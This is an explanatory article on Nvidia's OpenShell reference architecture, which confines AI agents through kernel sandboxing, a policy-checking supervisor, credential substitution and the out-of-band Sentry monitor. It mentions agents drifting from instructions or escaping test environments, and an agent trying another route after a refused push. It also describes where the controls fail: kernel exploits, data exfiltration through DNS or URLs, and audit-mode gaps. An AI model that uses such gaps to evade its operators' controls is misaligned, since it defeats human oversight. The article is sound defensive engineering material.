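# Nvidia's OpenShell Reference Architecture for running AI agents securely

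## What Nvidia announced and how the parts fit together

On 21 October 2026, at its GTC conference in Berlin, the chip maker Nvidia announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a design for computer systems that run AI agents and keep them within set limits. An agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running code or calling an online service, and receives the result, until it has finished the task. A reference architecture is a published plan of hardware and software that others can build from by buying or downloading the parts. *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the architecture alongside the DSX POD, a factory-built data center module that Nvidia introduced at the same event.

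Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, summarized the design by saying that agents can "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField", as quoted in *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026). Rubin is a generation of Nvidia's GPUs, the processors that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models. In the architecture, the models run on the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system of Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs. Vera is a CPU, or general-purpose processor. It runs the agents' own programs inside OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source runtime, which encloses agents and enforces rules on what they may reach. BlueField-4 is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory, separate from the host computer's. It runs Nvidia Sentry, security software that monitors agents and can cut them off.

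Huang's line somewhat overstates BlueField's role. Much of the governing happens on Vera, where OpenShell checks an agent's requests against written rules. BlueField adds a second safeguard on separate hardware in case OpenShell's checks fail.

### One step of an agent's work

If a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its billing software, the agent's model cannot do the work alone, because it only takes in material and puts out text. It needs a harness, an ordinary program that passes it context, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, a post from the summer of 2026, gives the coding tools Claude Code and Codex as examples of harnesses.

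The harness runs on a Vera CPU inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that also contains anything the agent starts, such as scripts it has written or programs it has downloaded. If the agent hands part of the job to a subagent, the subagent gets its own runtime and a fixed limit on its permissions. Before the agent starts, someone has to write a policy stating which files, programs, network destinations and credentials (passwords and access keys) it may use. The billing agent's policy might let it change the billing code, run the tests and reach the company's ticket system. OpenShell denies any access the policy doesn't grant.

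The harness gathers the fault report, the relevant code and a list of tools, and sends them to the model on the Vera Rubin system. The model returns text that proposes an action, such as running the billing tests, but the text itself changes nothing in the company's software. The harness reads the proposal and runs the tests on the Vera CPU, inside the sandbox, where the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls access to files) limits them to what the policy permits. The harness then adds the test results to the material for its next call to the model, which starts the loop again.

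When the model proposes an action outside the sandbox, such as commenting on the fault ticket, the request goes to the supervisor, an OpenShell component paired with each sandbox. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell* product page, the supervisor checks the request against the policy and only then inserts the real access key, which keeps the key out of the agent's workload.

In the technical post that accompanied the October announcement, Nvidia (2026) drew the BlueField-4 DPU between OpenShell and the models, with a further connection to tools and stored knowledge. Sentry, which uses Nvidia's DOCA software platform for BlueField, monitors the agent from the DPU. Engineers call this out-of-band monitoring because it happens on a separate system that the monitored machine does not run and cannot alter. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent in milliseconds if it tries to leave its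 software boundary.

OpenShell also has a gateway and a policy prover, which operate outside individual steps. The gateway is the control plane, the part of a system that manages the parts that do the work. It creates and deletes sandboxes and distributes their policies. The policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy permits more than the maximum the organization has set.

All of these controls are outside the harness, a placement Nvidia argued for in its summer post. Prompt instructions, a model's safety training and the harness's logic all shape what an agent is likely to try, but they depend on how the model behaves. Harnesses are also becoming easier to reprogram, which makes them a poor place to enforce guarantees. Nvidia therefore wants the boundary in place when the agent launches, with the harness starting inside it. If the runtime were just another tool available to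 the harness, the agent could choose not to use it.

That argument seems right, but the approach shifts much of the burden from the model to whoever writes the policy. If the policy is careless, the runtime will enforce the same mistakes every time, and Nvidia concedes in the same post that a policy can be wrong.

### From OpenShell to the full architecture

The October design was the last of three announcements in about seven months. Nvidia released OpenShell on 16 March 2026, together with a wider set of software called the Agent Toolkit (Ellis, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches OpenShell Runtime for Safer Autonomous AI Agents*). Much of the attention then was on always-on personal assistants. Nvidia presented OpenShell as part of NemoClaw, an open-source package that set up such an assistant with a single command in the cloud, on a company's own servers or on a PC.

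When OpenShell was still an early preview, Nvidia described the gateway as the point where the software evaluated an agent's actions before they reached the host machine. By September the supervisor checked outbound requests, and Nvidia now describes the gateway as the manager of sandboxes and policies. Older material on OpenShell may use the earlier description.

On 28 September, Nvidia combined OpenShell and Sentry as the Open Agent Safety Platform. The launch followed a series of reports from AI laboratories about agents that had escaped their test environments. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026) describes a two-layer system in which OpenShell enforces rules and Sentry isolates agents that look suspicious. OpenShell had left its preview stage by then. Mascellino's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (2026)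 reported that Nvidia called OpenShell broadly available and extendable to Arm and Intel processors.

The September design already put OpenShell on Vera CPUs and Sentry on BlueField-4, so the October architecture contains agents in largely the same way. In September, Nvidia had mentioned Vera Rubin systems as a setting where BlueField could watch the traffic to a model. In October, it added the machines that run the models to the design, which now covered a whole installation.

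According to Gibson, the platforms that can run Nvidia's design include Linux and Kubernetes (software for managing programs across many machines) from Canonical, SUSE and Red Hat; Microsoft Windows, through Microsoft Execution Containers; and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Nvidia also extends the design to its smaller RTX Spark, DGX Spark and DGX Station systems, for agents that work locally outside the data center, in places such as shops, hospitals and factories. These smaller systems are not Vera Rubin racks, so Huang's three-way division describes only the data-center form of the architecture.

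The wider scope suits Nvidia commercially. In September, its safety argument was a reason to use free software and, optionally, to add a network card and a CPU. By October, the same argument was a reason to buy the whole system. On 1 December, at GTC Washington, D.C., Nvidia announced the Vera RTX PRO Server, another machine for agent workloads, and named more companies that have adopted OpenShell.

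### The browser tab and the five principles

In its technical post on the September platform, Nvidia (2026) explained its reasoning by comparing agents to the early web. In the 1990s, a website could run code on a visitor's computer, steal private information or infect the machine with a virus. Encrypted connections and the lock icon helped, but Nvidia says the large gain in safety came when browsers began to isolate each page in its own sandbox, the tab, so that a rogue page could not infect the rest of the computer. Nobody had to rely on web developers to behave, because the browser no longer trusted their code. Nvidia argues that this kind of safety sped the web's growth, and it wants agents to be isolated in the same way.

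The browser comparison holds for the main point, which is that the control belongs outside the thing it controls. OpenShell treats every agent workload as untrusted, just as a browser treats every page, so the design does not require anyone to think of agents as malicious. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) reports that Nvidia uses the term "agent drift" for an agent moving away from its instructions. The causes are mundane: an ambiguous prompt, a bug, a missing tool, or a very long task.

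The browser tab offers little guidance on what access to give an agent, because an agent needs much more of it. Most web pages are useful with almost no information about the computer that displays them, but the billing agent is useless unless it can change the company's code and post to its ticket system. A sandbox for agents must therefore allow some access to outside systems, and its safety depends largely on who chose what to allow and how well they chose.

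Nvidia's post opens with a summary, generated by the company's Nemotron model, that gives five principles for the platform:

1. Policy should be verifiable. An organization should be able to establish what an agent's rules permit before the agent starts work, and the policy prover exists for this.
2. Enforcement should be out-of-band, on a system that the agent cannot reach or modify. This is the case for Sentry and BlueField.
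3. The operator should control the path to the model. An agent that cannot call its model cannot choose another action, which makes that connection a good place to stop it. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin POD systems, BlueField-4 sits on the only path from a node (a single computer in the system) to the model.
4. An agent's authority should grow with the visibility of its reasoning. The more an operator can see of how an agent arrives at its actions, the more the operator can allow it to do.
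5. Responsibility should be shared among AI laboratories, the enterprises that deploy agents and the makers of hardware.

Nvidia supplies parts for verifying policies, enforcing them out-of-band and controlling the path to the model. The principle about reasoning is harder to implement, because a DPU can record what passes between an agent and its model but cannot guarantee that the model's written reasoning includes the considerations that actually influenced its output. Shared responsibility is reasonable, and it makes a customer who writes a loose policy responsible for the result.

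### What was available in October

*NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported Nvidia's statement that the architecture was "available now". For a reference architecture, that means the plan and the accompanying software. Anyone could download OpenShell from the code-sharing site GitHub under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets people and businesses use and modify it for free. Nvidia directed builders to the Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design for deployment guidance. It is less clear whether Sentry is open source. A photo caption in The Straits Times describes both of the September tools as open source, but the October parts list describes only OpenShell that way.

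The hardware's availability is less clear. In March, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* described the platform's seven new chips, including Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs, as apparently in full production. Nvidia's own release that month put availability in the second half of the year. Nvidia cites CoreWeave's measurements of agent workloads on Vera CPUs, so at least one cloud company has had access to them. Nvidia had earlier expected only "early availability" for BlueField-4 during 2026, as part of Vera Rubin platforms. That wording suggests early customers would receive it inside a new system, not as a card they could order for their existing servers.

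Pogorelec writes that hardware manufacturers and cloud providers were still building the infrastructure to run the design, and that the banks BBVA and Santander were exploring it. So a company could have started using OpenShell on the day of the announcement, but getting the full combination of Rubin, Vera and BlueField-4 depended on what its suppliers could deliver.

Accounts differ on whether the design needs BlueField-4 and Sentry. Mascellino calls Sentry an optional hardware layer. Abinaya describes it as an extra for organizations that need more protection and adds that the platform can run on non-Nvidia hardware. But Gibson lists BlueField as part of the architecture.

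According to its product page, Nvidia offers OpenShell for supported local, cloud and on-premises environments, including ones cut off from outside networks, and does not require a DPU. The same page defines the Open Agent Safety Platform as the combination of OpenShell and Sentry with the BlueField-4 DPU. BlueField-4 is therefore optional for running OpenShell alone but a standard part of the full design. An organization that leaves it out still has the sandbox, the supervisor and the policy, but loses the only monitor that an agent can't reach after taking over the host computer.

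## How the sandbox confines an agent

OpenShell confines an agent mainly through the Linux kernel. A program needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over a network, so its own code can't bypass limits the kernel enforces. An agent in an ordinary container shares its kernel with the host machine, which is the weak point of this approach.

Nvidia reorganized the sandbox in OpenShell's 0.1 series, and the latest version in its documentation is 0.1.7. The supervisor now runs outside the sandbox, but as late as June 2026 Nvidia described one running inside every sandbox, next to the agent. Nvidia's guides from May and June still give the fullest account of some kernel settings, but they describe the older arrangement.

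### From creation to launch

When someone requests a sandbox, OpenShell's compute driver (the part that works with Docker, Kubernetes or another hosting system) creates a supervisor and a separate workload to hold the agent. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the driver also sets up a protected channel between the two and blocks every other network route out of the workload. A small OpenShell launcher inside the workload starts the agent only after the supervisor confirms that the boundary is in place.

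The agent can run only while that channel works. If the supervisor disconnects, the launcher freezes the agent. If the connection does not recover before a deadline, OpenShell terminates the workload. A company can therefore lose some work when a supervisor crashes, but the agent doesn't keep running unsupervised.

The agent's process must also lose most of its powers before the agent's code runs. Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, from May 2026, gives the exact order for the older design:

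1. Privileged helper programs prepare an isolated network environment.
2. An early filter blocks some of the most dangerous kernel functions, such as attaching file systems and loading new kernel code.
3. The process that will become the agent enters the isolated network environment.
4. It gives up its administrator identity.
5. It turns off core dumps, the copies of memory that a crashing program can leave on disk.
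6. It accepts limits on which files it can reach.
7. It accepts a wider filter on its requests to the kernel.

The order matters because later steps block actions that earlier ones need. For example, a process has to read the system's lists of users and groups to change its identity, so it changes identity before the file limits apply. The last filter blocks the request that the process used to enter its network environment.

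In the current design, the driver builds the network boundary from outside, and the workload runs under a single unprivileged identity. Some of the older steps have probably moved or disappeared as a result, but the agent still starts last.

### What each Linux mechanism does

Every Linux process runs as some user. The administrator, called root, can do almost anything on the machine. Linux divides root's power into capabilities, such as the power to reconfigure the network, so that a process can hold one without the others. OpenShell runs the agent as an ordinary user with no capabilities.

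Some programs, such as `sudo`, normally run with root privileges even when an ordinary user starts them. A kernel setting called `no_new_privs` prevents that, and OpenShell's May guide lists enabling it as a startup step.

An agent running as an ordinary user can still read much of the system, along with any private keys stored under the same account. Landlock, a kernel security feature, can restrict the agent to particular files and folders. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, the kernel's guide to the feature, that a file rule names a folder and the actions a process may perform on everything below it. The kernel then denies any action the rules cover but do not allow. Landlock can't grant access that another control refuses, so it adds to the machine's existing protection.

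Within one set of rules, Landlock grants access to a file if any rule on the file or any folder above it allows that access. If a policy makes a project folder writable and separately lists a settings file inside it as read-only, the agent can still change the settings file. It is safer to keep protected files outside the writable folder.

Seccomp, another kernel feature, limits which system calls a process can make. A system call is a request to the kernel, such as "open this file" or "start this program". Landlock can let an agent open one file and not another, whereas seccomp can remove a whole kind of request. Nvidia's May guide lists several groups of blocked calls:

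- Calls that attach file systems or change the root folder, which can help a process escape from a container.
- Calls that inspect other processes or read their memory.
- Calls such as `bpf` and `io_uring_setup`, which Nvidia classes as ways to bypass normal kernel controls.
- Calls that could help a process evade the filter, including the one that installs a new seccomp filter.

Operators cannot edit this list. In the 0.1 series, seccomp also intercepts the agent's attempts to open network connections so the supervisor can check them first.

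Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of part of the system. A network namespace has its own network connections, and the older OpenShell put each agent in a network namespace whose only route led to a program that checked its traffic. A user namespace has its own user IDs, so a process can be root inside the namespace and an ordinary user on the host.

In June, OpenShell offered user namespaces as an option on Kubernetes, according to Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. With the option on, an attacker who broke out of the container would be an unprivileged user on the host. The option was off by default, and Nvidia had not verified that it worked with its own software for giving containers GPU access.

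User namespaces are useful when the operator sets them up, but letting the agent create them is risky. A Linux process needs no capability to create one and receives every capability inside it. Salaün notes that `no_new_privs` does not prevent this and that creating a user namespace exposes more of the kernel to attack. The May version of OpenShell's seccomp filter therefore stopped the agent from creating its own user namespaces.

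### Why generated code cannot shed the limits

A coding agent usually runs as more than one program. The harness starts a command shell, the shell starts a test program, and the test program may start several more. Linux attaches Landlock and seccomp restrictions to a process, and each new process inherits them from the process that started it.

Suppose the billing agent from the earlier example writes a Python script that tries to read an employee's private key. The harness starts Python, which inherits the harness's limits, so the kernel blocks the script from opening the key file. The block doesn't depend on anyone inspecting the script or recognizing it as harmful. Nvidia's current product page likewise says the controls stay in place for generated code and child processes.

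Inheritance is also why OpenShell has to apply the limits before the harness starts any helpers. New processes inherit the limits, but the limits don't automatically spread to processes already running, so helpers started earlier could remain unrestricted.

These controls don't stop an agent from taking unwise actions that its permissions allow. If the billing agent has write access to the code folder, it could delete every test there without breaking a file rule.

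### A file and process policy, line by line

The policy for a sandbox is a text file in YAML, a common format for settings. The following example for the billing agent adapts samples in Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference*, as it stood in September 2026:

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only:
    - /usr
    - /lib
    - /etc
    - /proc
  read_write:
    - /tmp
    - /dev/null
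landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: "1500"
  run_as_group: "1500"
```

- `version: 1` identifies the policy format. OpenShell accepts no other value.
- `filesystem_policy` opens the file rules.
- `include_workdir: true` lets the agent read and change its working folder, which would contain a copy of the billing code.
- `read_only` covers installed programs (`/usr`), shared program code (`/lib`), system settings (`/etc`) and the kernel's information about running processes (`/proc`). The agent can use Python but can't replace it with an altered copy.
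- `read_write` adds a folder for temporary files (`/tmp`) and a device that discards whatever a program sends to it (`/dev/null`).
- `landlock` and `compatibility: hard_requirement` tell OpenShell to abandon the launch if it can't apply the file rules in full.
- `process`, with its two `run_as` lines, runs the agent as user and group number 1500, an ordinary identity. OpenShell rejects 0, the number for root.

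Every other path stays closed, and OpenShell rejects some careless entries, such as one that makes the whole file system writable.

The `hard_requirement` line deliberately overrides the default, `best_effort`. Under `best_effort`, OpenShell skips a listed path that it can't open and applies the remaining rules. This is convenient when one policy serves several software images, because a folder may exist in only some of them. But if the kernel doesn't support Landlock, OpenShell logs a warning and starts the agent without any Landlock rules, so the agent can open whatever its user account can.

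In May, Nvidia's *Support Matrix* listed seccomp as required and Landlock as recommended. Linux kernels before version 5.13 don't have Landlock. Leaving Landlock optional is a strange default for a system that otherwise holds back the agent until its controls are ready. Nvidia recommends `hard_requirement` wherever a gap in file isolation is unacceptable, and an organization that gives agents access to anything valuable should probably use it.

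### What can change while the agent runs

OpenShell fixes some controls when it creates the sandbox and lets operators update others later:

| Control | Can it change in a running sandbox? |
|---|---|
| File access | No |
| User identity and system calls | No |
| Network destinations | Yes |
| Service credentials | Yes, but new environment variables need a new process |

Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, which is why a running program can't pick up new ones.

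The difference follows largely from where each control operates. Linux offers no way to remove Landlock rules from a process once they are in force, and the process can only add further restrictions. This stops an agent from loosening its own limits, but it also prevents an operator from giving a running agent access to another folder. The supervisor makes network and credential decisions from outside the agent's process, so it can load new rules without changing that process.

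The network side has at least one exception. In the September reference, if a sandbox started without a rule for unexamined TCP traffic (TCP is the basic protocol for most internet connections), an operator could not add one while the sandbox was running, because OpenShell had to set up support for such rules at startup.

If the billing agent turns out to need a folder that its policy omits, the operator has to destroy the sandbox and create another. This is tedious in the middle of a long job, so it may tempt operators to grant broad file access at the start, when they know least about what the agent will need.

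### Where the sandbox runs

OpenShell can run a sandbox using Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or a microVM. Docker and Podman run containers, which package programs with the files they need but use the host machine's kernel. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

| Hosting | What holds the agent | What it shares with the host | What an attacker gains from a full kernel exploit |
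|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | A container | The host's kernel | The host and the other containers on it |
| Podman | A container run without root | The host's kernel | The host and the other containers on it |
| Kubernetes | A pod on a cluster machine | That machine's kernel | That machine and the other pods on it |
| MicroVM | A small virtual machine | The hardware and the virtualization software | The virtual machine, but not yet the host |

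Podman runs without root privileges, so an attacker who escapes through a flaw in the container software has only an ordinary user's powers. This helps much less if the flaw is in the kernel, which enforces the limits on every user. With either Docker or Podman, the supervisor runs in its own container on the same machine as the agent, so an attacker who controls the kernel can reach the supervisor and the real credentials it handles. On Kubernetes, the supervisor runs in its own pod, and the danger depends partly on whether that pod is on the same machine as the agent.

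An attacker who takes over a microVM's kernel can switch off Landlock and seccomp inside it. But the supervisor runs outside the microVM, as a process on the host, and OpenShell gives the microVM no network device. To reach the host, the attacker must exploit a second flaw, in the virtualization software. On Linux, part of that software (KVM) runs in the host's kernel, so the separation is strong but not absolute.

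Macs are a partial exception because Docker Desktop already runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so the agent shares that machine's kernel rather than the macOS kernel.

The microVM is the best choice for an agent that runs unreviewed code, at least where the hardware supports it, but an operator has to select it. Nvidia's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* stated in May that the gateway looked for Kubernetes, then Podman, then Docker, and never selected the microVM automatically.

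Nvidia has been less careful about the shared kernel in its marketing than in its technical pages. In *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026), it claimed that Landlock and seccomp "cannot be bypassed through container escape techniques". This is reasonable for an escape that gets around only the container's own boundaries, since the kernel restrictions stay attached to the process, but wrong for one that exploits the kernel. Landlock and seccomp are part of the kernel, so an attacker who controls it can disable them. Seccomp makes such an attack harder by blocking the agent's access to many kernel functions, but the agent can still exploit a flaw in a function it is allowed to use. Sentry's separate hardware is meant partly for this case.

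### What OpenShell adds to existing Linux tools

OpenShell builds on Linux's existing kernel isolation mechanisms and adds none of its own, as Open Source For You's *Securing AI Agents On Linux* noted in August. The article describes the older design, but this is still true of version 0.1.7. A skilled administrator could build much of the same sandbox by hand.

Setting up the same confinement without OpenShell would be laborious, though. Salaün's example of a fairly simple Landlock setup takes many lines of C code, with separate provisions for different kernel versions. The administrator would also need a seccomp filter, a suitable user account and a different way of blocking the network for each hosting system, all applied in the right order. OpenShell turns a short policy into these settings and uses the same policy with all four kinds of hosting. It also adds features that the kernel tools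 lack, chiefly the outside supervisor that must confirm the boundary before the agent starts.

Using established tools seems the right decision. Kernel developers maintain them, and people outside Nvidia can examine them and have used them for other purposes. But OpenShell inherits their flaws and can't repair them, so whoever runs the host still has to keep its kernel up to date.

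## How requests, credentials and policies are controlled

Limiting which files an agent can read doesn't stop it from misusing the data it needs. The billing agent has to read the company's billing code, and it can try to send anything it reads to someone else. OpenShell therefore routes all connections out of the sandbox through the supervisor, which decides whether to make each one on the agent's behalf.

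### The path of a request

Suppose the billing agent runs `git fetch` to download the latest code from GitHub. Nvidia's current architecture guide describes the following path:

1. Git tries to open a connection to github.com. Seccomp holds the attempt before any data leaves the sandbox.
2. The OpenShell launcher inside the sandbox uses the kernel's records of running processes to identify the program that made the attempt.
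3. The launcher forwards the request to the supervisor over their protected channel.
4. The supervisor checks the request against the policy and adds any credential the policy allows.
5. If the policy permits the request, the supervisor opens the connection to GitHub itself and relays the traffic. Otherwise it refuses.

OpenShell logs the decision either way, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in a directory of security tools.

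DNS lookups, which turn a name such as github.com into a numeric address, also go through the supervisor. Otherwise an agent could send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up.

A program can't avoid the supervisor by ignoring its network settings, because the sandbox has no other connection. Docker and Podman turn off networking in the agent's container. On Kubernetes, OpenShell relies on a network rule that lets the agent's pod reach only the supervisor. This rule works only if the cluster's networking software supports it, so an operator should test the rule before relying on it.

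The supervisor needs to know which program is calling because each network entry in a policy lists programs as well as destinations. In the version that Nvidia's June guide describes, OpenShell also checked the programs that had started the caller and took a cryptographic fingerprint of each program on first use. If a program's file changed later, OpenShell refused its connections. This catches a program replaced mid-session, but not one altered before its first connection.

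### What happens without a matching rule

OpenShell denies connections by default. If no policy entry covers the combination of destination, port and program, the supervisor refuses the connection, so it can stop an attack without recognizing it as one.

Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running containers, tested this in July with a command that tried to send the contents of an agent's environment variables to an outside server. The testers ran the command themselves, assuming an attacker had already fooled the model. OpenShell blocked the request because the server wasn't on the list of allowed servers. In an otherwise identical setup without OpenShell, the command sent the data.

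An operator can begin with a short list of allowed destinations and use the log of refusals to extend it. OpenShell also shows refused destinations to the operator, who can approve them while the agent works. An approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so a few hasty approvals on a long job can give the agent much wider access than anyone planned.

An attacker who controls a domain name can point it at a machine inside the company's network, so in June OpenShell also checked the numeric address behind each permitted name. It blocked private addresses unless the policy listed the exact host or the address range. It always blocked the address that many cloud providers use to give a machine its own credentials, even if the policy listed it.

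Default denial does little to limit what an agent sends to an allowed destination. If the billing agent is allowed to connect to GitHub, an attacker could ask it to upload the code to a different GitHub repository. Preventing this requires rules about the content of the request.

### Rules about content

Each HTTP request has a method. GET normally retrieves data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE usually create, change or remove it. A policy that allows only GET requests to a ticket system lets an agent read tickets but not close them.

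OpenShell has to decrypt the agent's traffic because HTTPS encrypts the method, path and body of every request. If the supervisor only relayed the encrypted traffic, it could detect that the agent was connecting to the ticket system, but not whether the agent was reading a ticket or deleting one.

To read encrypted requests, OpenShell creates a certificate authority (an issuer of the certificates that prove a website's identity) for each sandbox and sets common programs in the sandbox to trust it. The agent's encrypted connection ends at OpenShell, which reads the request and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. This breaks programs that need to present their own certificate to the service. The operator can exempt such a destination, but OpenShell then can't apply content rules or handle credentials for it.

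The method isn't enough for every service. In GraphQL, a query language for web services, reads and writes are typically both POST requests to the same address, so only the body distinguishes them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools, has a similar problem. The June guide covered HTTP, GraphQL and WebSocket connections, and Nvidia's current product page also lists MCP.

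| Traffic | Where the action appears | A read to allow | A write to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | Method and path | `GET /tickets/41` | `DELETE /tickets/41` |
| GraphQL | Operation in the body | A query for ticket 41 | A mutation that closes ticket 41 |
| MCP | Tool call in the body | A call to `get_ticket` | A call to `delete_ticket` |

These rules depend on the service doing what its labels suggest. An MCP tool named `get_ticket` could still change the ticket, and a badly designed website can delete a record in response to a GET request. Some GraphQL clients send a short code for a stored query instead of the query's text. Nvidia advises operators to refuse these codes unless they keep a trusted list of what each one does.

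A read-only rule also doesn't stop data from leaving, because a program can put data in the URL of a GET request. The rule protects the service from unwanted changes, but the operator still has to trust whoever runs that service.

### How an agent uses a key it doesn't have

Many of the services an agent uses require a password or access key. Developers usually put the key in an environment variable, where any program the agent runs can read it. OpenShell instead puts a placeholder string there that is useless outside the sandbox.

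The billing agent's programs include the placeholder in their requests as if it were the real key. The supervisor checks that the policy allows the connection, then checks that the policy allows this credential to go to this destination. If both checks pass, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the key. If the agent sends its GitHub placeholder to the ticket system, the ticket system receives a useless string.

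In the June version, operators had to switch on substitution separately for keys inside a request's body or a WebSocket message. The supervisor also has to decrypt the traffic before it can make a substitution.

Keeping keys from the agent is one of the stronger parts of the design, because the agent then can't leak them by printing them in a log, saving them in a file or including them in a message to the model. After the operator deletes the sandbox, the agent's programs have nothing left that would give access to the account.

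But the agent can still use the key. If the GitHub key can delete repositories and the policy allows a deletion request, the supervisor will attach the key to that request. An operator should therefore also limit the key's permissions at the service that issues it, for example to reading a single repository.

### Calls to the model

A call to the model contains much of the agent's current context, such as code, tickets and earlier results, so the choice of model provider determines which company receives that material.

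The early-2026 version of *How OpenShell Works* has the fullest account of how OpenShell handles calls to models. The harness could send these calls to `https://inference.local`, an address that worked only inside the sandbox. OpenShell then removed any credentials the sandbox had supplied, added those of the model service the operator had chosen, and forwarded the request. If the harness called another provider directly, OpenShell applied the ordinary network rules and refused the call unless the policy listed that provider.

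This lets an operator switch models without giving the harness a new key or restarting the sandbox. A company could also send its most sensitive work to a model on its own machines. But OpenShell handled requests to `inference.local` before consulting the network policy, so the choice of model service controlled where those requests went. Someone reviewing only the network policy entries would not see where most of the agent's data went.

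OpenShell 0.1.7, released on 3 November, handles traces (records of an agent's steps) in much the same way. The agent sends them to a reserved address. The supervisor then labels them with the sandbox's identity and passes them to the operator's collection system, whose location is hidden from the agent.

### A coding agent that can read but not push

Suppose the company wants the billing agent to download code from its repository on GitHub but wants a person to review any changes before they go back. Sending changes back is called pushing. The following lines extend a sample from Nvidia's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* (2026) with content rules:

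```yaml
network_policies:
  github_read:
    name: github-read
    endpoints:
      - host: github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/acme/billing.git/info/refs*"
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: "/acme/billing.git/git-upload-pack"
      - host: api.github.com
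        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - { path: /usr/bin/git }
      - { path: /usr/bin/gh }
```

- `host` and `port` name the destination. Port 443 is the standard one for HTTPS.
- `protocol: rest` turns on inspection of each HTTP request.
- `enforcement: enforce` blocks requests that break the rules.
- `rules` lists the permitted requests to one repository, `acme/billing`.
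- `access: read-only` is a ready-made rule for GitHub's programming interface, which can also change files.
- `binaries` limits the entry to Git and GitHub's own command-line tool, `gh`.

The rules for github.com have to allow a POST because Git requests the list of branches with GET and then downloads the code with POST. The read-only preset would block downloads as well as pushes. Git names these services from the server's side, so `git-upload-pack` handles downloads and `git-receive-pack` handles pushes.

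| What the agent tries | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch: list the branches | GET to `info/refs` | Allowed |
| Fetch: download the code | POST to `git-upload-pack` | Allowed |
| Push: list the branches | GET to `info/refs` | Allowed, but changes nothing |
| Push: send the changes | POST to `git-receive-pack` | Refused with error 403 |
| Edit a file through `gh` | PUT to api.github.com | Refused with error 403 |
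| Download a page with `curl` | Connection to github.com | Refused, since `curl` isn't listed |
| Push over SSH | Connection to port 22 | Refused, since the port isn't listed |

After the refused push, Git reports an error and the harness passes it to the model. The model may propose another way to make the change, such as editing the file through `gh`, so the policy has to cover both of GitHub's addresses. The agent can still change its local copy and leave the work there for a person to review and push.

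The read-only preset also blocks many ordinary `gh` lookups, because `gh` sends them as GraphQL POST requests. An operator who wants to allow these lookups would have to add GraphQL rules.

If the operator left out `enforcement: enforce`, the push would succeed wherever the key permitted it. In June the default setting was `audit`, in which OpenShell logged violations but still forwarded the requests. Nvidia recommends testing the rules in `audit` mode before switching to `enforce`. This is sensible, but if the operator forgets to switch, OpenShell will log violations without blocking them, however carefully the rules are written.

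Nvidia's March sample has neither the `protocol` line nor any content rules. It lists the two GitHub addresses and the two programs, so OpenShell would check only those and relay each request without reading its contents. An agent with that policy could push to any repository its key allowed it to change.

### What the gateway does

The gateway manages sandboxes, keeps the current policies and credentials, and sends each supervisor the ones it needs. It doesn't decide on individual requests. Each supervisor opens the connection to the gateway, so the gateway doesn't need a network route into every sandbox.

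A company can use one gateway for many teams. Nvidia's product page describes separate workspaces, each with its own permissions and access to services, so the billing team can use its GitHub key without sharing it with the marketing team's agents.

The gateway also issues each supervisor two tokens, one for identifying itself to the gateway and another for its sandbox. Both are valid only for a single run of a single sandbox. The sandbox can verify its supervisor's token but can't create one, so an agent inside it would find nothing it could use to impersonate the supervisor.

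Anyone who controls the gateway can change the policy of every sandbox it manages. Surprisingly, gateways could start without authentication until version 0.1.6, on 27 October, according to Agent Security Index.

When a supervisor can't reach the gateway, the agent keeps working. The mid-2026 version of *How OpenShell Works* explains that the supervisor keeps the last settings it received, and the file and process limits stay in place. Losing the supervisor, by contrast, freezes the agent. Letting agents continue without the gateway makes sense in a system with many agents, since a brief fault in one gateway would otherwise stop them all.

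The drawback is that an operator can't withdraw access through a gateway that is down. If the billing agent misbehaved during an outage, the operator would have to stop its container directly or use a separate control such as Sentry. On shared systems, Nvidia recommends tokens that expire, which supervisors renew through the gateway. A long outage could therefore leave a supervisor without a valid token for its sandbox, which may eventually stop the agent too.

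### Where the supervisor runs

Nvidia moved the supervisor out of the sandbox in the 0.1 series, so its documentation from May and its October post give different locations for it.

In the older design, the supervisor started the agent as a restricted process. Nvidia's *Kubernetes Sandbox Topology*, from mid-2026, lists only one supported arrangement for Kubernetes, in which both run in the same container. The supervisor needed privileges to do things such as reconfigure the network and inspect other processes, and Kubernetes had to grant these to the whole container. OpenShell removed them from the agent's process before starting it, but an agent that regained them could have tampered with its own controls.

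With the supervisor outside, the agent's workload no longer needs any special privileges. The supervisor probably moved in version 0.1.0, which *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* (Blanco, 2026) dates to 28 September. Nvidia's overview of the series mentions "new isolation primitives" but doesn't tie the move to a particular release.

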